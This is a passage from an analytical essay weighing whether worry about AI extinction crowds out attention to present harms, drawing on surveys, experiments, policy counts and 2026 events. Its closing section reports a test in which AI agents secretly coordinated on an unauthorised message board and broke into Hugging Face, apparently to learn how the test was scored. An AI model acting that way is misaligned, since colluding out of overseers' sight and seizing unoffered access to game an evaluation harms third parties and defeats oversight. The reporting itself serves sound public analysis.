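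If extinction stories distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, and the result only just missed significance after correction. The larger third study did not replicate this result. From its figures, the true effect probably lay between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. However, the third study had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one from each category, so it was not an exact replication. But even a simple average of the two results is a fall of only about 0.15 points.

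In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Extinction may be a weak message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children moved them most and messages about existential risk least. Campaigners who want governments to restrict AI because they fear extinction therefore have a tactical reason to talk about present harms as well.

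*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Worry and budgets

Her caution is right. A person can become more afraid of one thing without becoming less afraid of another, but a foundation that gives $60 million of its $100 million to research on extinction has only $40 million left for everything else. The money is also allocated by foundation staff, heads of department and officials, most of whom have spent more time thinking about AI than the participants spent reading five headlines. Even as a test of the media, the experiment is incomplete, because the control group read nothing, whereas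 a story about extinction on a real front page takes the place of another story.

A critic who claims that extinction research takes money from something else has to work out where the money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving has its roots in effective altruism, whose other main causes are global health and animal welfare. If its staff had never worried about superintelligence, they would more likely have paid for malaria nets than for research on biased algorithms. So for these donors, Floridi's comparison with poverty is stronger than the newer comparison with AI's present harms.

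The arguments about talent are more evenly balanced. A computer science student choosing a doctorate can study fairness or loss of control, but seldom both. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the complaint of AI ethics researchers that the other side has been better at organising, recruiting students, and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. Some alignment researchers dispute that the imbalance exists. Because the two groups seldom write papers together, a student who joins one probably does little for the other. But many of the students who chose alignment would otherwise have taken ordinary jobs in the technology industry, so ethics research did not lose them to alignment.

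Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that AI ethics organisations had continued to receive funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. This rules out a collapse, but ethics research might have grown faster without competition from extinction research. The bankruptcy of FTX allows a better test. If extinction research had been drawing people and money away from work on present harms, some of both should have returned when extinction research lost one of its two largest donors. Tracing what the Future Fund's grantees did next could show whether this happened.

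### What American lawmakers write about

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
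|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The community's central fear, an AI that pursues its own goals, appears in under 6% of the documents. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many and privacy in almost five times as many. The documents show little sign that worry about extinction has taken over federal policy.

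A critic can find some support in the table, though. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception, weapons development and an AI's ability to copy itself, so it covers much of what the community worries about. Detailed measures on jobs and the environment are also very rare. But Hung and colleagues suggest this is instead because lawmakers find it easier to write rules for risks that fit an existing category, such as privacy, than for harms that are diffuse, politically contested or nobody's clear responsibility. This could explain why they neglect both unemployment and misaligned AI, even if neither issue has crowded out the other.

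The counts measure attention, not its causes, and they leave out general laws, such as those on employment or pollution, that also apply to AI companies. They can't show whether a senator's staff dropped a bill on automated hiring to work on superintelligence, but they make it hard to argue that this has happened on a large scale in Washington.

### Hughes's case for politics

The complaint that the community avoids politics is older than most of the dispute about distraction. *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* (Treder, 2009) quoted the futurist Jamais Cascio, who said that leading proponents of the Singularity described the future "in language devoid of politics and culture". Cascio thought they were leaving out two of the factors most likely to shape any intelligence explosion.

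In 2013, Hughes argued that left-wingers distrusted Singularitarianism because it suited libertarians such as Peter Thiel and Peter Diamandis, who he said dismissed inequality and global warming as problems the Singularity would solve. In his view, someone who expects to be "in the Kingdom of Heaven" soon has little reason to pay higher taxes or cut carbon emissions now.

Hughes agreed that AI and related technologies might advance very fast, but he thought millennialist beliefs about a sudden leap led people to overestimate its likelihood. He expected the social effects to build up gradually, giving voters and governments time to respond. He therefore wanted technoprogressives to take part in existing struggles over internet freedom, cyberwarfare and welfare. In his view, the outcomes of these struggles would determine how well societies could control dangerous AI later, and whether people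 who lost their jobs to machines would get a basic income.

His argument applies to fear as well as hope. Cutting carbon emissions is pointless if AI will fix the climate in 2040, and just as pointless if AI will kill everyone that year. But both conclusions require near-certainty. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that AI will soon make climate policy irrelevant, for better or worse. Even a policy whose benefits would all come after that keeps 70% of its expected value, which is still a good reason to support it. The argument fits the young Yudkowsky, who was nearly certain. It fits effective altruists much less well, since most of them still give global health and poverty a high priority.

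An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang bears on the same point. In March 2024, according to UC Merced, they told three groups of people that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly raise or lower their support for government safety nets. However, the participants read about unemployment rather than a coming paradise, and reading one short forecast is very different from believing in the Singularity for years.

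### What community organisations have asked for since 2023

In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause, and others have asked for binding law. The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Bareis and colleagues, it also helped to draft SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. MIRI's draft treaty would limit AI training worldwide.

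These proposals would use state power against some of the richest companies in the world, so it would be unfair to call them technical rescue by a few experts. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because of the burden it would place on California's AI industry. Bareis and colleagues report the criticism that such bills steer debate towards speculative threats. Critics who make this argument object to what the community wants to regulate, but they concede that it wants regulation.

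The critics are less convincing when they cite the political connections of Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as evidence that the existential-risk agenda has reached the centre of American policymaking. Andreessen is an accelerationist, and critics who group him with the people who drafted SB 1047 cannot explain why the two sides want opposite laws.

Hughes's criticism still applies to redistribution. SB 1047 and the draft treaty would restrict how companies build the most powerful systems, but would not tax the companies' profits or support workers replaced by AI. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons doesn't need a policy on pensions. Leaving out redistribution would be a distortion only if members thought the distribution of wealth had stopped mattering. The field also still puts much of its effort into engineering, and probably more than half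 of its full-time workers do technical research.

Two questions that Hughes put to his own side have lasted better than the rest of his essay. He asked whether technoprogressives were ready to support international police action against unsafe AI, when similar efforts against other weapons of mass destruction had led to the invasion of Iraq. He also asked about off-switches for the internet, which might stop a dangerous AI but would help repressive governments control their citizens. Anyone who supports a treaty with inspectors and limits on research now has to answer questions like these. People can want governments to act without wanting democratic control, and a treaty led by the United States and China could bring a great deal of government action with little democratic control.

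### Catastrophe through ordinary harms

Some writers reject the choice between present harms and extinction because they think the first could lead to the second. A critic of the Singularity described something similar in an essay for Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015). The essay called the alarm about superintelligence a distraction from a nearer disaster, in which people hand control of their affairs to machines that cannot think. It said the danger was hard to see because each step "makes good local sense", like using a calculator for long division.

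Ten years later, researchers concerned with existential risk made a related case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues. In its scenario, AI systems replace workers, produce more and more of the culture, and take over the work of government. Institutions then slowly stop serving human interests because they no longer depend on people to function. This requires no AI rebellion or single breakthrough. The paper calls for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which is close to what Hughes wanted.

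Kasirzadeh (2024) states the idea most explicitly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A "decisive" catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An "accumulative" one results from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Financial crises and power grid failures spread in a similar way, when a local fault overloads the parts connected to it.

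She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Countries that no longer trust one another or their own news cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

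Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, as it must be in an existential catastrophe.

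Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe people sliding towards disaster without resisting, through feedback loops that only make things worse. Historically, workers and voters have organised against technologies that threatened them, and governments have changed course. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

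If he is right, Hughes had good reason to think that gradual change is easier to control democratically. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They argue that citizens can pressure a government partly because it needs their work and taxes, and that gradual automation could remove that need before most people notice. Slow change gives people more time to act, but their power to act may shrink as the years pass. The disagreement is about whether people can respond faster than they lose power, and the answer determines whether labour law and antitrust policy are a distraction from AI safety or a large part of it.

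Kasirzadeh recommends both kinds of protection. Central controls on the most advanced systems, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, would guard against a sudden takeover. A network of regulators, each watching one sector and sharing its findings, would look for accumulating damage, as financial regulators look for systemic risk. Funders would still have to divide money between the two. Her account covers only harms that could weaken a whole society, and she accepts that many harms could not. A hiring program that rejects qualified women, for example, may not make the collapse of civilisation any more likely, so the case for fixing it has to rest on its unfairness to those women.

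## Whether outsiders reach the same priorities

Many people who neither hope for digital immortality nor count trillions of future lives now fear extinction by AI, so those beliefs cannot be the only reasons for the fear. But someone can think AI might kill everyone and still consider another problem more urgent. And if outsiders learned the fear from the community, their agreement is not fully independent.

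### What AI researchers answer

The usual reference is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

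AI Impacts, the forecasting group behind the survey, defends these figures in its *FAQ*. The survey asked about outcomes of this kind in four different ways, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. But a bigger change of format can shift the answers far more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey on existential risk in which the wording of a question changed people's estimates by a factor of 750,000, the difference between 5% and one in 15 million. Few people have a settled number in mind for such a question, so the 5% is better evidence that researchers take the possibility seriously than that they think its probability is 5%.

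Non-response is another weakness, since roughly one in seven of the 20,000 or so researchers who were sent the survey took part. Depending on how the rest would have answered, the share of all these researchers who put the risk at 5% or more could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Neither extreme is likely, and Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more willing to take part than others. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took a doomer's perspective. Community insiders also ran the survey, through AI Impacts, which was based at MIRI for years.

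The result can depend heavily on who attends. At a 2026 public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries a more open question about what worried them about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the answers told "a very different story" from the headlines about doom. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still think first of something else when asked what is worrying. This is odd by the community's arithmetic, since a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. The researchers may not treat a quick estimate as something to act on, or they may not think priorities should come from multiplying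 probabilities by deaths. Either way, they accept something close to the community's premise without adopting its ranking of priorities.

More recent surveys have asked about the pace of development. In one that Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The surveys' questions differ too much to establish a trend, and a researcher may want to slow development because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks.

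AI systems give similar estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including the community's essays and news reports about them, so their estimates are far from independent.

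### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Many people in AI safety suspect that their colleagues are unworried because they have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 invited. Most had published at a major machine-learning conference or were doing doctorates. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is reasonable if they think the danger is real but gets too much attention.

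Field asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to Omohundro's point that systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same subgoals. Field also asked about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

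Other explanations also fit the data. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The test vocabulary is largely the community's own, including coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a superintelligence should do. Knowing these terms is a sign of contact with the community as well as of understanding the danger, so a critic who thinks the community talks people into being afraid would predict the same correlation.

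Field tested whether arguments change minds by giving each participant one of four short readings at random. Three discussed the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not discuss extinction. Opinions hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the case, though a few minutes' reading is much less than a course. The sample was also small, and only 87 people reached the final part. The published averages for AI safety researchers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

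### Senior scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and neither came from the Extropians or LessWrong. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He had expected AI to take another thirty to fifty years to surpass people, but changed his mind partly because many copies of one digital network can each learn something different and then share all of it almost at once, which people cannot do. This argument does not depend on immortality, space settlement or the value of future generations.

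Bengio's case is less independent of the community, since he cited Bostrom when he wrote about rogue AI in 2023. But someone who learns an argument from others can still add to our confidence in it by checking it, as a mathematician does by checking each step of another's proof. Bengio was well placed to check the claims about how neural networks learn, though he has no special expertise on whether a superintelligence could defeat governments and armies.

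*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates of 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. It lists Yudkowsky above 95%, Karnofsky at 50% and Paul Christiano, who has long worked on alignment, at 46%. Hinton's and Bengio's figures are high enough to justify a great deal of concern, but much lower than those of several prominent members of the community. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is below 0.01%. All three know how neural networks work, so a difference in that knowledge cannot explain their disagreement.

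News reports often blur the line between insiders and outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano in support, saying he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano's opinion is well informed, but he is not new to the subject.

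### What people have signed

Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Scher and colleagues cite it as evidence of broad agreement among experts. But the statement says that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so someone who thinks all three deserve more money, and that pandemics deserve the most, could honestly sign it.

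In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Transhumanism or longtermism cannot plausibly explain why this group signed. But the institute, which wrote the text and collected the names, is one of the community's own organisations, and signing does not show how much time or money the signatories would give to the cause.

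Employees of AI companies have asked for less. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 of them warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it down, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Their warning carries some weight because they can see unreleased systems. But they also have an interest in rules that would bind their competitors, and some entered the field through the community.

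### The public

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which offered different options, 17% called destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Politico poll took place within days of the warning from Anthropic's researcher and much news coverage of it, but the fear was already common in the YouGov survey.

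In the Politico poll, most people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk (70%), as did most who voted for Trump (60%). About half of all respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% considered the warnings marketing.

This is strong evidence that ordinary people can fear extinction by AI without belonging to the community. It does little to show that the fear is correct, because most respondents have no way to check, and nearly a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime for one reason or another. People also don't seem to act on the fear much. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

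Opinion on policy also depends on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters supported a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until safeguards exist and to ban superintelligence. Voters can support that proposal because they fear extinction or unemployment, or because they dislike the technology companies. None of these polls shows that voters would put AI ahead of the cost of living or healthcare. Messages about jobs and children moved people more than messages about extinction, which suggests that most voters would not.

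### Washington and Beijing

Officials have more information than the public, but they too can learn the arguments from the community. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of 111 national security specialists, including former senior officials and retired admirals and generals. A majority considered the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, which does not invalidate the answers but is a reason to look closely at the questions and at who agreed to respond. The finding also concerns catastrophe, which can fall far short of extinction.

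The Trump administration has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the administration's position that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Someone could make this argument and still believe that the risk of extinction is large. Vinge gave much the same reason in 1993 for thinking that nobody could prevent superhuman AI.

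China's statements on AI risk have been mixed. When American companies began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk.

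The Party has no sympathy for libertarian transhumanists, so the essay is good evidence that the argument can convince people who reject the community's politics. It is weaker evidence that they reached the argument independently. "Intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase, and the idea could have reached Beijing by several obvious routes. For example, the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) included the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, as well as Bengio and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The Party also likes arguments for state control of powerful companies. One essay, even in Qiushi, doesn't show that the Party has decided to put preventing extinction ahead of economic growth.

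### AI as a normal technology

Some experts who know the arguments well still reject the ranking. The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a new AI method from making useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and institutions adopt the products and reorganise around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a sudden improvement in the laboratory would change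 the world only gradually.

"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes intelligence from power, whereas Yudkowsky has relied since the beginning on a link between them. It argues that an AI becomes powerful when people give it access to money, machines and decisions, and that organisations will not trust a system with important work until it has proved reliable on less important work. On this view, an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would have failed long before anyone gave it the means to do so. The paper recommends making society more resilient to accidents and attacks, and opposes restricting advanced AI to a few developers because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

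This disagreement is about facts, some of which can be tested. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of common ground with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and humans may lose control within a few years. Both sides accepted that the world would not stay normal if AI able to do nearly everything people can do arrived and spread within a decade, but they disagree about whether such AI will arrive and spread that soon.

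Other objections have held up less well. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogued dozens of objections in *AI Risk Skepticism*, but they sorted them by the mistake they thought each one contained, which assumes the objections are wrong. A common one was that superintelligence was hundreds of years away. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared safety work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents still agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. That was a respectable opinion in 2015, but it is hard to defend now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

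The objection to the numbers remains strong. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) points out that figures such as an Anthropic researcher's 10% are not based on data, and that stating a guess as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. This applies equally to LeCun's 0.01%, because if nobody can estimate the risk well, a very low figure needs as much justification as a high one.

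### Forecasts and the pace of AI research

The community's early dates, such as Yudkowsky's target of 2010, were much too soon. More recent forecasters have tended to make the opposite error. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress, though company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts were too cautious, but the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions) underestimated progress the most.

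Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, so he might be expected to favour his own side, but he also reported his own mistake. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September. The superforecasters' poor record on the speed of progress matters because they had rated the danger from AI well below the specialists' estimates. That record makes their low estimates less reassuring if they were based on slow progress, but not if the main reason for them was a belief that people would keep control even of very capable AI.

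There is now also evidence on self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects related figures. When Anthropic compared its researchers' and its AI's choices of what to do next in a project, the AI's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help.

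AI can do a large share of the research without speeding it up much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74% as long as before, making it only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work, including whatever is hardest to automate, and experiments would still have to run on a limited supply of chips. These figures support the premise that AI could improve quickly, and they have made an intelligence explosion much easier to take seriously, but they do not show that one has begun. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in one respect, since an AI company can adopt its own tools far faster than a hospital can.

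### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, the testing organisation, published a *Brief independent investigation* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

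The episode closely resembles the old argument about goals. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company, and the agents had no apparent hostility towards it. They were trying to do well on a test, and breaking in helped. The break-in is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will get only the power organisations choose to give it, because these agents took access that nobody had offered. METR has close ties to the community, but the break-in happened regardless of who investigated it.

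The July incident gives less support to the premise that people could never regain control. People discovered the attack, investigated it and changed their plans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the company paused its own model training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* credits incidents and warnings like these with moving self-improving AI to the centre of public debate, but doubts that competing companies will slow down. People who expect a gradual transition predicted roughly this kind of response. Yudkowsky would answer that a more capable group of agents might have hidden the attack until it was too late to respond, and the July incident can't settle whether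 he is right.

Extinction is even further removed from the available evidence. To go from breaking into a software company to causing extinction, an AI would need the means to kill people everywhere or keep them powerless permanently, and it would have to succeed against governments trying to stop it. No incident so far has tested whether an AI could do this, and no forecast scored in 2026 or survey of present opinion could test it either. An outsider who wants to judge whether it could happen has to rely on arguments, as the Extropians did.
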